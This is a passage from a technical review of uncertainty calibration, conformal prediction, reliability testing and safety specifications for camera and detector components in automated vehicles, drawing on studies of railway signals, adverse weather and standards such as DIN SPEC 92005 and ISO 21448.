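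An engineer who needs at least 90% coverage from nearly every calibration set can choose a higher quantile. With the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, coverage follows Beta(95, 5) and falls below 90% for only 2.5% of calibration sets. The prediction sets are larger because average coverage rises to 95%. Like uncertainty wrappers, this method provides a bound at a stated level of statistical confidence.

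### Conformal risk control

Coverage treats each output as right or wrong, but a detector can find four of the five pedestrians in an image. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the guarantee to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the level of caution. For a detector, λ can set the confidence threshold at 1 − λ, so that a higher λ keeps more boxes. Let the loss for each image be the fraction of its objects that the detector misses, and let B be the largest possible loss, here 1. The engineer calculates R(λ), the average loss over n calibration images, and chooses the smallest λ for which

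n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α. The second term covers the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the new image. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.2, the condition is 0.99 R(λ) + 0.01 ≤ 0.2, so the detector may miss at most about 19.2% on average across the calibration images.

The proof again uses exchangeability. If λ were chosen with the new image's loss included, so that the average loss over all 100 images was at most α, the new image's expected loss would also be at most α, because it is equally likely to be any of the 100. The formula always gives a λ at least as conservative as this one, and a more conservative λ cannot raise the loss, so the bound still holds.

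Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on COCO, defining the loss as the fraction of object classes that a network missed in each image. With a 10% limit on expected loss and 4,000 calibration images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.96%.

The guarantee fails for losses that can rise with λ, such as the share of reported boxes that are false. The expected loss can then be close to B, whatever the budget. One remedy replaces each image's loss at λ with its highest loss at that or any greater λ. This restores the guarantee but makes the system unnecessarily cautious unless the original loss almost never rises. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with applying the same correction to the average loss, which gives a lower risk curve. Angelopoulos and colleagues had proved that the second correction works as the number of calibration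 cases grows without limit, but had not proved it for a finite number. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof of the guarantee needs only stability, meaning that one additional case barely changes the chosen λ. Using losses that never rise is one way to ensure this.

### Railway signals

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied these methods to detecting signals on French railway lines. They took 3,414 images from 41 videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint, with frames at least five seconds apart to limit repeated views of the same signal. They added a margin around each predicted box so that the enlarged boxes would cover the real signals with an error rate of 10%.

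The result depended heavily on whether the guarantee covered individual boxes or all signals in an image. A guarantee for individual boxes applied only to signals that the detector had found. The pretrained detector YOLOv5m did best by this standard because it reported few boxes but placed them accurately. When the guarantee covered all signals in an image, no margin was large enough for two of the three pretrained detectors, including YOLOv5m. A margin only enlarges boxes that a detector has reported, and these two found nothing in too many images that contained signals.

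The third pretrained detector, DiffusionDet, could meet all three image-level guarantees. The table shows their stretch, a measure of how much the boxes had to grow.

| Guarantee for DiffusionDet | Stretch |
|---|---|
| In 90% of images, boxes fully cover at least 75% of the signals | 9.8 |
| Boxes fully cover 90% of the signals in an image, on average | 3.2 |
| Boxes cover 90% of the signals' area, on average | 1.6 |

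Andéol and colleagues call the boxes from the first guarantee unusable in practice. An error rate of 10% is very high for a railway signal, and they think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach sufficiently low risk levels. They expect certified detection to need larger datasets and better detectors.

### Choosing the threshold, the margin and the classes

The railway study fixed the confidence threshold at 0.3. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the threshold as well. Its method first chooses a threshold that keeps enough boxes, then chooses the margin around each box and the set of possible classes. These later choices depend on the threshold, so ordinary risk control does not cover them. The method therefore calculates two thresholds, using the more cautious one on new images and the slightly less cautious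 one to calibrate the margins and class sets. The difference between the two thresholds allows the proof to work with a single calibration set.

They tested the method on COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The error budgets were 2% for the number of boxes, 5% for position and 5% for class. With the best settings for the detector DETR, boxes had to grow by only 6% and class sets contained an average of 1.04 classes. The combined error in position and class was 10.0%, equal to the sum of their two budgets.

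The first step gives a weak guarantee because its loss compares the number of boxes with the number of objects but ignores where the boxes are. A box on an empty patch of road can therefore make up for a missed pedestrian. To keep this loss to 2%, DETR kept about 19 boxes per image, more than twice the average number of objects.

### Detection in bad weather

Taylor and colleagues used only the threshold step to fit the per-condition thresholds described earlier, with a 20% budget for missed objects. They replaced the box count with a stricter loss, the fraction of objects without a matching detection.

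On DAWN, the set of photographs in fog, rain, sand and snow, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when all conditions shared one threshold. The share of missed objects there exceeded the budget in 98% of 200 random splits. A separate threshold for each condition reduced the share to between 18.8% and 19.4% in all four. On BDD100K, the detector also missed 28–36% of objects at night when its threshold was calibrated on clear days, and separate night thresholds brought the share back within the budget.

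The drawback was the 1.6 to 117 false alarms per image already mentioned, which the method does not limit. It also could not have met an error limit of 10%, because more than 10% of objects had no usable box at all. The car must also identify the current condition to pick the right threshold, but the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog.

They propose a parameter that lets the user set how many false alarms count as much as one miss, and they keep boxes according to the resulting threshold. They have evaluated this only in part. They still plan to run the main comparison and to add a step that would provide a guarantee on missed objects.

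### Bounds for a whole drive

An error bound for one image does not cover a whole drive, because the car makes a new estimate many times per second and each steering command affects the next image. The simplest solution is to divide the acceptable error rate among the time steps. For 95% confidence over 100 steps, each step needs 99.95% confidence. This requires at least 1,999 calibration drives, and the resulting bounds are often too wide to be useful.

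Geng and colleagues instead treat a whole trajectory as one case, so that dependence between neighbouring images does not violate exchangeability. They also let the error bound vary with the system's state. For example, suppose a camera's position error stays within 0.1 metres at low speed but reaches 0.5 metres at high speed because of motion blur. A single bound would have to be 0.5 metres at every speed. Their method divides the possible states into regions, finds a bound for each, and uses a search algorithm to choose regions that add as little uncertainty as possible to the later analysis.

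That analysis uses the known equations of motion and the controller to calculate every state the system could reach if the perception errors stay within their bounds, then checks whether any of these states is unsafe. If none is, the system stays safe for the whole trajectory with the chosen confidence. Geng and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR. In both cases, the calculated sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with bounds that varied only over time.

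This comes closer than the other applications to what a safety assessor needs, because it turns a perception error into a statement about the vehicle's behaviour. But it depends on accurate equations of motion and on new trajectories coming from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

### Guarantees that useless outputs can meet

A component can meet a coverage guarantee without being useful. If a monitor outputs {pedestrian, no pedestrian} on every frame, the set always contains the correct label but gives the car no information. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random nonconformity scores produce valid sets, which are then random selections of classes just large enough to reach the required coverage.

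This also happens with real detectors. Taylor and colleagues repeated four of the sequential risk control experiments with the detector YOLOv8x. In three of them, the class sets contained an average of 38 to 67 classes out of the 80 in COCO. The original results were similar. In the fourth, the sets contained 0.75 classes on average, which means many were empty. The class error was close to its 5% budget in all four.

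The method can hide a software fault. In one configuration, the original paper reported a stretch of 4.5, but Taylor and colleagues measured 1.2. They traced the difference to code that probably misplaced the boxes when it processed several differently sized images at once. In their test, this fault cut the detector's average precision from 45 to 11. The published boxes still met their 5% limit on position errors because the method had enlarged them until they covered the objects. This explanation is based on one configuration and 300 test images. If it is right, an assessor who checked only the error rate would have approved a faulty detector.

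An assessor therefore also has to limit the size of the sets or the number of false alarms. This again requires discrimination, because sets can be small on easy inputs and large on hard ones only if the scores separate the two.

### Averages over unequal cases

Like calibration, coverage is an average over the whole population, so errors can concentrate in one kind of case. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is 90%. No method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

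Calibrating each group separately, as Taylor and colleagues did for weather, guarantees average coverage within each group, provided that the system can identify the group at run time and that cases within it are exchangeable. Each group needs its own calibration data. With 99 cases per group, coverage would vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so at least one of 20 groups would probably fall below 85%.

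For safety, a separate threshold for each class may be more useful. The system compares the softmax value of each candidate class with that class's threshold, so it does not need to know the true class of a new input. If 95% of pedestrians in the calibration data have a softmax value of at least 0.008 for "pedestrian", the network that gave a pedestrian a value of 0.01 would include "pedestrian" in its set. The set is then guaranteed to include "pedestrian" for 95% of pedestrians, however rare they are in the data.

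Even this version treats missing a pedestrian on the pavement the same as missing one in front of the car. Risk control can give more weight to severe misses, as long as the loss stays bounded. But if a severe miss counts 100 times as much as a minor one, the term B/(n + 1) also becomes 100 times as large, and the engineer needs about 100 times as many calibration cases to make it as small as before.

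### When exchangeability fails

Cars violate exchangeability routinely. Successive frames resemble each other, fog can last for hours, and a new city looks different from the one where engineers collected the calibration data. Several versions of the method relax the assumption, but each replaces it with another:

| Version | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted for a new mix of inputs | Average coverage under the new mix | Engineers know how much more or less common each input has become, and the right answers for given inputs have not changed |
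| Weighted towards recent cases | Average coverage minus a penalty for the shift | Recent labelled cases resemble the new one |
| Adaptive | Average coverage over a long run | The system learns the right answer after each prediction |

In the earlier weather example, the share of rainy frames rose from 20% to 70%. The first version gives each rainy frame a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and each dry frame a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, then takes the quantile of the weighted scores. The uneven weights make coverage less stable. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 weighted frames are equivalent to about 390 unweighted ones.

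The penalty in the second version depends on the total variation distance ε between the distributions of each calibration case and the new case. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same case. Coverage is at least 1 − α minus twice the weighted average of ε. If ε is 0.01 for every case, a 90% guarantee becomes 88%. But if the calibration images are clear and the new one is foggy, ε is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Engineers don't know ε exactly in advance, so they have to guess how quickly to reduce the weight of old cases.

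Adaptive conformal inference (2021) needs no assumption about how the data changes. It makes the prediction sets larger after each error and slightly smaller after each success, so that the error rate approaches α over time. A car could use it for predictions that soon prove right or wrong, such as where another vehicle will be in one second. It cannot use it for a pedestrian the detector missed, because the car gets no feedback about the miss. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so many errors can occur at the start of a fog bank if few follow later.

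In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) assess safety in a new environment without using conformal prediction. They first build a model that allows a range of perception error rates and calculate a bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour. They then use data from the new environment to estimate the probability that its error rates lie within this range. The resulting guarantee has two parts. For example, there might be an 80% chance that the model covers the new environment, and if it does, the system is safe in at least 95% of runs. When conditions change, this guarantee visibly weakens, whereas a conformal threshold carried from clear weather into fog keeps its nominal 90% even though its actual coverage may have fallen. But the method needs recordings from the new environment to assess the change.

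## How much data it takes to demonstrate a very high confidence level

The conformal guarantees described so far allowed error rates between 2% and 20%. A car that acts on a confidence of 0.9999 needs a much lower error rate, because at most one in 10,000 outputs with that score should be wrong. At that rate, a test with 5,000 cases would usually contain no errors, so an assessor would learn little from the observed frequency but could still calculate which error rates the test rules out.

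### Tests without an error

Let q be the real error rate among outputs in a chosen confidence range, such as all scores of 0.9999 or more. If n test cases are independent, the probability that all n outputs are right is (1 − q)ⁿ. The assessor rules out every q for which this probability is below 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q).

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/q. After n error-free cases, the error rate is therefore below 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

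| Claim: wrong at most once in | Error-free cases for 95% confidence | For 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 10,000 | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

Only outputs in the chosen confidence range count toward the test. If 40% of a component's outputs score 0.9999 or more, getting the 30,000 cases for the third row takes 75,000 labelled outputs. The labels also have to be more reliable than the component. If annotators mislabel one case in 1,000, they will produce about 30 apparent errors in a test that allows none.

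A component that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test. If its real error rate is one in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about 3.5 in a million, 28 times lower than the claimed rate.

### Tests with errors

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the calculation to tests in which errors occur. If k of n outputs are wrong, the upper bound is the error rate u at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of 5%:

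Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. For k = 0, this is the zero-failure formula. Demonstrating a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 cases with one error, 63,000 with two and 170,000 with ten. The engineer has to fix the number of cases in advance, because extending a failed test gives a bad component a second chance to pass.

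Measuring an error rate takes far more data than putting an upper bound on it. The standard error of a rate q observed over n cases is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is 10% of q when n is about 100/q, or a million cases for a rate of one in 10,000. An upper bound is enough for a requirement that limits only overconfidence, but a requirement that also limits underconfidence needs an estimate of the rate.

### Refuting a claim is cheaper

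Suppose a component's scores imply an error rate of one in 10,000, but its real rate is one in 1,000. Over 5,000 cases, the implied rate would produce 0.5 errors on average, while the real rate would produce five. An assessor who rejects the component at three or more errors will catch it 88% of the time, and will wrongly reject a component whose real rate is one in 10,000 only 1.4% of the time.

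Passing this test proves much less. Even if all 5,000 outputs are right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is six in 10,000, six times the claimed rate. The test also rarely detects smaller overstatements of confidence. If the real error rate is twice the claimed one, the component makes three or more errors only 8% of the time.

### Consecutive frames are not independent cases

If a pedestrian is in view for five seconds, a camera running at 30 frames per second records 150 images of the same person in the same clothes and light. Let ρ be the correlation between errors in any two of these frames. For estimating the error rate, m frames are then worth

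m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 150 frames are worth about two, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/ρ = 2. The equivalent of 30,000 independent cases would take about 15,000 pedestrians and 2.3 million frames.

An assessor who does not know ρ can treat each pedestrian as one case and count it as an error if any frame is wrong. If every pedestrian appears in the same number of frames, the share of wrong frames cannot exceed the share of pedestrians with a wrong frame, so the bound holds for frames too. Demonstrating the bound this way takes 30,000 pedestrians with no wrong frames. Pedestrians filmed on the same drive also share the weather and the state of the lens, so the independent unit may be the whole drive.

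The two ways of counting can give very different sample sizes. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, calibrated error estimates for a blood cell classifier on 2.3 million measurements from 33 healthy donors. If a rare trait in the donor caused errors, the relevant sample size would be 33. A trait that none of the 33 had could still occur in up to 8.7% of people.

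Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) show in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* that ignoring this dependence can make a system overconfident. Their network classified ten successive images of each traffic sign, and a majority vote over the images reduced the error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%. One method estimated the probability that the vote was wrong by multiplying the error probabilities of the individual images. Its estimates were overconfident over almost the whole range of scores. Overconfidence added 0.0056 to its Brier score, compared with 0.000007 for estimates on single images.

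### New conditions and new versions

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a component passes with 30,000 error-free cases in clear weather. In use, 1% of its outputs in the same confidence range come from fog, where 5% are wrong. Fog alone causes five errors per 10,000 outputs, five times the limit, and no amount of clear-weather testing would have revealed them. An assessor who assumes nothing about untested conditions has to count every output in those conditions as wrong. The claim then fails if they account for more than one output in 10,000.

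Burton argues that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for automated driving, so measured failure rates only approximate those on the road. The problem is worse for the strictest claims, because lower target failure rates need more exact estimates. Burton therefore wants direct testing combined with evidence about what causes the errors and how well the rest of the system catches them.

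Changing the component also invalidates earlier test results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Retraining can change a network's output on any input, so strictly speaking, the count of error-free cases restarts at zero.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper applies these bounds separately to different conditions. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced the method with traffic sign recognition as their example. It treats the component as a black box and works in four steps:

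1. Engineers list factors that could affect the component, such as rain, darkness, distance or a dirty lens, and record them for each training case.
2. An algorithm builds a decision tree that splits the cases by these factors until each final group, called a leaf, contains cases with a similar error rate. One leaf might hold all cases with heavy rain and a distance of more than 15 metres.
3. The engineers count the errors in each leaf on separate calibration data and calculate an upper bound at a chosen confidence level.
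4. In operation, the wrapper finds the leaf that matches the current conditions and reports its bound as the uncertainty.

Domain experts can check whether the tree's splits make sense. Another part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the system is outside its intended scope, for example from GPS coordinates. Kläs and Sembach assume, as a worst case, that outputs outside the scope are never correct. If the probability of being outside is 0.1% and the leaf's bound is 1%, the total uncertainty is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99, or about 1.1%. To report an uncertainty of one in 10,000, the wrapper would have to estimate at least a 99.99% probability that the system was within its scope.

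Leaf size limits how low the reported uncertainty can be. For an error-free leaf with m cases and a confidence level C, the bound is 1 − (1 − C)^(1/m). Groß and colleagues required at least 200 cases per leaf and a confidence level of 99.9%, so the uncertainty for the smallest leaves could not be below 3.4%. Larger leaves allow lower values, and the lowest in their study was 0.72%, which applied to 66% of the test cases. That is still 72 times as high as one in 10,000. Reaching one in 10,000 at the same confidence level would take 69,000 error-free cases in a single leaf, or about 1.4 million for a tree with 20 such leaves. Engineers therefore have to choose between estimates specific to the situation and estimates that can be very low.

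Even 0.72% may be too low for signs the network has never seen. The calibration images showed only 392 physical signs, each under 28 simulated combinations of weather and other conditions. If each sign counted as one case, 392 signs with no errors would give a bound of 1.7%.

The tree's uncertainty estimates also change abruptly. A pedestrian at 14.9 metres can fall into a different leaf from one at 15.1 metres and receive a very different estimate. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) tested five smoother replacements on simulated pedestrian detection. It assigned each recorded sequence entirely to calibration or evaluation, so that similar frames could not appear in both. Random forests, which average many trees, had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 against 0.122). But overconfidence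 contributed 0.059 to the forests' score and less than 0.000001 to the tree's, so the single tree is the safer choice.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the wrapper with conformal prediction. The wrapper's estimates for single outputs were the most reliable, although conformal prediction produces sets of answers and was not designed for that task. For sets, combining the two methods adapted best to the input and came closest to the required coverage under different conditions.

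Conformal prediction does not reduce the amount of data needed. If it uses the largest of n calibration scores as its threshold, the probability that the real error rate exceeds q is (1 − q)ⁿ, the same expression as in the zero-failure bound.

### The argument about ultra-high reliability

One error in 10,000 is a modest target for safety engineering. A component that processes ten frames per second at that error rate would be wrong on an average of 3.6 frames per hour. Aircraft engineers faced much stricter targets decades ago, and the dispute about whether anyone could verify those targets also applies to learned components.

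Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years on average. At ten inputs per second, the target corresponds to an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

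Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten testing enough. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to this progress and calculated that the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been fixed, but that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Demonstrating very high confidence through testing is more practical for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input per day and a test time of 0.1 seconds per input, the expected test would take only 1.3 years. A neural network can also process recorded images faster than a camera produces them. However, faster computers do not remove the main limit, because someone still has to record and label enough independent situations.

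Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should estimate the probability that it survives another t hours as

t₀/(t₀ + t).

If the only evidence is a period of operation without failure, the chance of surviving as long again is 50%. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a million more is about 0.1%. Much higher confidence requires strong evidence from other sources.

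### Prior evidence

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) accept that it would take an infeasible number of miles to demonstrate safety by road testing alone, but object that calculations of this mileage ignore what engineers know before testing. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses this knowledge while guarding against optimism.

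In a simple version, the assessor has a prior confidence θ that the error rate is at most ε, a goal stricter than the claimed limit p. The assessor then assumes the least favourable case that fits this belief, in which the error rate is either exactly ε or just above p. After n error-free cases, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the claim is an error rate of one in 10,000 and the goal is one in 100,000. An assessor with a prior confidence of 90% reaches 95% confidence after about 8,300 error-free cases, instead of the 30,000 needed without the prior. With a prior confidence of 50%, the assessor needs about 33,000 cases, so the prior doesn't reduce the testing. With a prior confidence of 95%, no testing is needed. Any reduction comes entirely from the prior, so the prior needs as much scrutiny as the test.

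Such a prior is hard to justify for a neural network. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would support a prior of about 92%, but only if somebody had demonstrated that each of the ten products met the strict goal. In the later *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they suggest treating good development practice as evidence that software contains no faults at all. This could work for a small, simple program, but nobody expects a pedestrian detector to be right on every image.

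Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concedes that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. Tests on successive video frames would be dependent. Salako and Zhao (2022) extend the method to dependent tests in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by also treating the probability that one failure follows another as unknown.

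### Redundancy

Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of data needed. If a camera component and a radar component each handle about 3,000 cases without error, an assessor can show that each is wrong at most once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are also independent, both are wrong on the same case at most once in a million cases. Showing this directly would take 3 million error-free cases.

Butler and Finelli argue that the assessor must also demonstrate that different versions of a program fail independently. They describe three versions that each fail once in a million executions and vote on the result. With one execution per second, the system's failure probability is about one in 100 million per hour if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as about 1% if they do not. Measuring a very low rate of joint failure takes as long as testing the whole system. They also cite an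 experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions written by separate teams can still fail together because some inputs are difficult for all of them. Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving, and the camera and the radar component are each wrong in 10% of foggy cases and never wrong otherwise. Each is wrong once in 1,000 cases overall. Even if their errors within fog are independent, both are wrong in 1% of foggy cases. That is one in 10,000 cases overall, 100 times the rate expected if their errors were independent across all driving. Redundancy reduces errors tenfold in this example, but the assessor can claim only the reduction that joint test data support.

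Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that their original argument set a fixed numerical limit, because what can feasibly be claimed depends on the system and the available evidence. Where a target is out of reach, they see the alternatives as not deploying the system, deploying it with limited confidence, or openly setting a less strict target as a decision about acceptable risk.

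## Writing calibration requirements into safety specifications

Once engineers know which error rates their test data can support, they can write one into the safety specification. Suppliers design a component to the specification, and assessors test it against the same specification. A requirement such as "the confidence shall be reliable" helps neither group, because no test result could contradict it.

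### Calibration as a guarantee

In 2018, Czarnecki and Salay proposed using perceptual uncertainty as a performance measure for defining safety requirements. Burton gives prediction certainty a place in a safety contract, which combines assumptions about the operating conditions with guarantees that the component must meet whenever the assumptions hold. For an input i and the component's output M(i), the contract is

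A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)), for every i,

where A stands for the assumptions and G for the guarantees. The guarantees can cover what the component has to detect, how accurately, how little small changes such as sensor noise may affect it, and how well its confidence matches the probability of being right. No realistic component meets such a contract on every input. Burton therefore adds an acceptance criterion, as ISO 21448 requires, so that the guarantees only have to hold with a stated minimum probability.

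An assessor can check an accuracy requirement, such as locating obstacles to within 20 centimetres, separately for each obstacle. Calibration cannot be checked this way because no single output can violate it, so the specification has to define the population of inputs over which calibration must hold.

Burton shows that even a simple requirement, such as "detect a pedestrian in the road", needs to specify what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the component must detect one, how much of the body may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. A calibration requirement needs the same details because they determine which outputs count as correct.

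Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, leave confidence out of their definition of reliability. They argue that a network's confidence reflects how well an image fits the learned function and cannot match the real probability that the network is right. They would specify a pedestrian detector by its precision, recall and box overlap, measured separately at 10–20 and 30–50 metres. These ranges relate to braking distances of 10 metres from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h.

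Their criticism is correct for many networks before recalibration. But recalibration often removes most of the mismatch, so the criticism is a better reason to test confidence than to ignore it. Their proposal also relies on a correct statement of uncertainty, because it includes the mean and spread of the detector's position errors. In their example, objects are on average 1 metre further away than predicted, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If an object is predicted at 30 metres, the car can plan for a distance of 28 metres, which is three standard deviations below the corrected distance of 31. If the errors are normally distributed, the object is closer than 28 metres in about 0.1% of cases. If the real standard deviation is 2 metres, this rises to about 7%.

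### Deriving criteria from the application

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) turns each measurable need of an application into three items: a description of the relevant data, a measure of quality and a threshold. For example, an automated car should overtake a cyclist only if it is highly certain that it can stay at least 1 metre away throughout. The relevant data are then scenes with at least one cyclist close to the car, mostly on urban roads. A suitable measure might be the share of overtaking manoeuvres in which the real distance was smaller than the car's estimated lower limit, with a threshold of one in 1,000.

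The right measure depends on what the system does with its uncertainty estimates. Being right on average is enough if engineers only record the estimates to improve the system later. Estimates that trigger an action have to be right in individual critical scenes, and Sicking and colleagues suggest that slightly overstating uncertainty may be welcome as a safety margin.

They also point out that the uncertainty estimate usually has to work in a wider range of conditions than the component. A detector specified for clear weather does not have to find pedestrians in fog, but its confidence has to fall in fog, or a monitor that relies on that confidence will not detect that the car has left its operational design domain. A calibration requirement that copies the detector's operating conditions would not cover this case.

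Thresholds are the hardest part to derive. An engineer might start from a tolerable rate of collisions with pedestrians and work back through planning, prediction and tracking to a threshold for one detector. Sicking and colleagues call this process inevitably qualitative because it needs many additional assumptions. They recommend that several experts write criteria independently, and that the team then check whether a component could meet every criterion but still not meet the underlying need.

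### What the standards contain

The most specific document is DIN SPEC 92005, *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), which is free. According to Kulaga's *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, a consortium of experts wrote it on the initiative of the German company IABG. DIN published it as a publicly available specification, so it is not a full national standard.

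Chapter 7 of the DIN document, "Requirements and recommendations", has twelve clauses. According to the contents list, they include separate clauses on statistical confidence (7.7), calibration (7.8), overconfidence (7.9) and system integration (7.12). Separating overconfidence from calibration makes sense for safety, because calibration measures such as expected calibration error (ECE) treat overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

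In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Chapter 7 of DIN SPEC 92005 contains both, and its clause headings do not distinguish them. If a contract only demands compliance with the standard, the supplier can treat every "should" as optional. A buyer who wants a recommendation to be binding has to write it into the contract as a "shall". The chapter covers twelve topics in about four pages, so it leaves most of the detail, such as numerical limits for a particular component, to the project.

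An informative annex, which adds no requirements, applies the specification to a drone that uses a camera to find its landing pad. The network outputs a probabilistic detection of the pad, which the system fuses into its estimate of the drone's state. The annex compares how this estimate and its uncertainty change over time with and without the fusion. Kulaga describes how, in such a landing, the system can also stop the manoeuvre and hand control to a human operator if the uncertainty is too high. With an overconfident detector, the fusion would give a wrong pad position too much weight, and the resulting low uncertainty could prevent the handover.

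An international counterpart to the German document is in preparation. The proposal, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, is on the British Standards Institution (BSI) website and has almost the same chapter plan. It lists nine published or planned AI standards, on subjects such as functional safety, robustness and risk management, and states that none of them considers uncertainty quantification in detail. The list omits the standards for road vehicles. According to the DIN project page, a joint group on functional safety and AI systems is responsible for the work. The ISO/IEC catalogue lists the project at stage 20.00 (the start of drafting), dated 6 August 2024, so engineers cannot yet cite it as a finished specification.

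ISO 21448 requires vehicle-level acceptance criteria for each safety goal, such as an acceptable accident rate, which engineers then refine for subsystems such as perception. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) explains that engineers must also translate the goals into measurable properties of the network and set a target for each. Calibration can be one of these properties if engineers decide it matters for the safety goal. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, is based on the same approach.

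UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, is more relevant to what happens after release. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold that engineers attach to particular claims in the safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) explains that crossing the threshold means the claim no longer holds. Some indicators count past harm, such as accidents. Others are meant to give early warning, such as the number of low-confidence classifications.

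The assessment catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) requires developers to specify at least one metric for the quality of the uncertainty estimates, together with target intervals. But it lets them choose the metric and intervals, so a team could comply by setting a loose limit on expected calibration error.

### From a vague wish to a testable clause

A hypothetical example shows what a complete requirement needs. A driverless shuttle carries staff around a factory site at up to 20 km/h. A camera component reports its confidence that the next 15 metres of the path are clear. A monitor keeps the shuttle at its current speed if this confidence is at least 0.99 and otherwise slows it to walking pace. A laser scanner covers the same path. The first draft of the requirement is "The confidence shall be reliable."

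The engineer first has to identify what uses the confidence score. The monitor only checks whether the score is at least 0.99, so the safety requirement can be limited to outputs that meet that threshold. If Bayesian fusion also used the score, the requirement would have to cover the whole range of scores, and the fused result would need its own test.

The shuttle runs in dry daylight, rain, darkness and during shift changes, when many people cross its path. The component has to pass separately in each condition, so that good results in daylight cannot compensate for bad ones in the rain. The requirement also has to define "clear". Burton and Herd note that engineers may not fully understand what counts as a pedestrian, and suggest simplifying the requirement to cover all obstacles, human or not. For the shuttle, a path is clear if it contains no object taller than 10 centimetres.

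Only overconfidence is dangerous here. Underconfidence makes the shuttle slow down unnecessarily, so the engineer limits it in a separate availability requirement.

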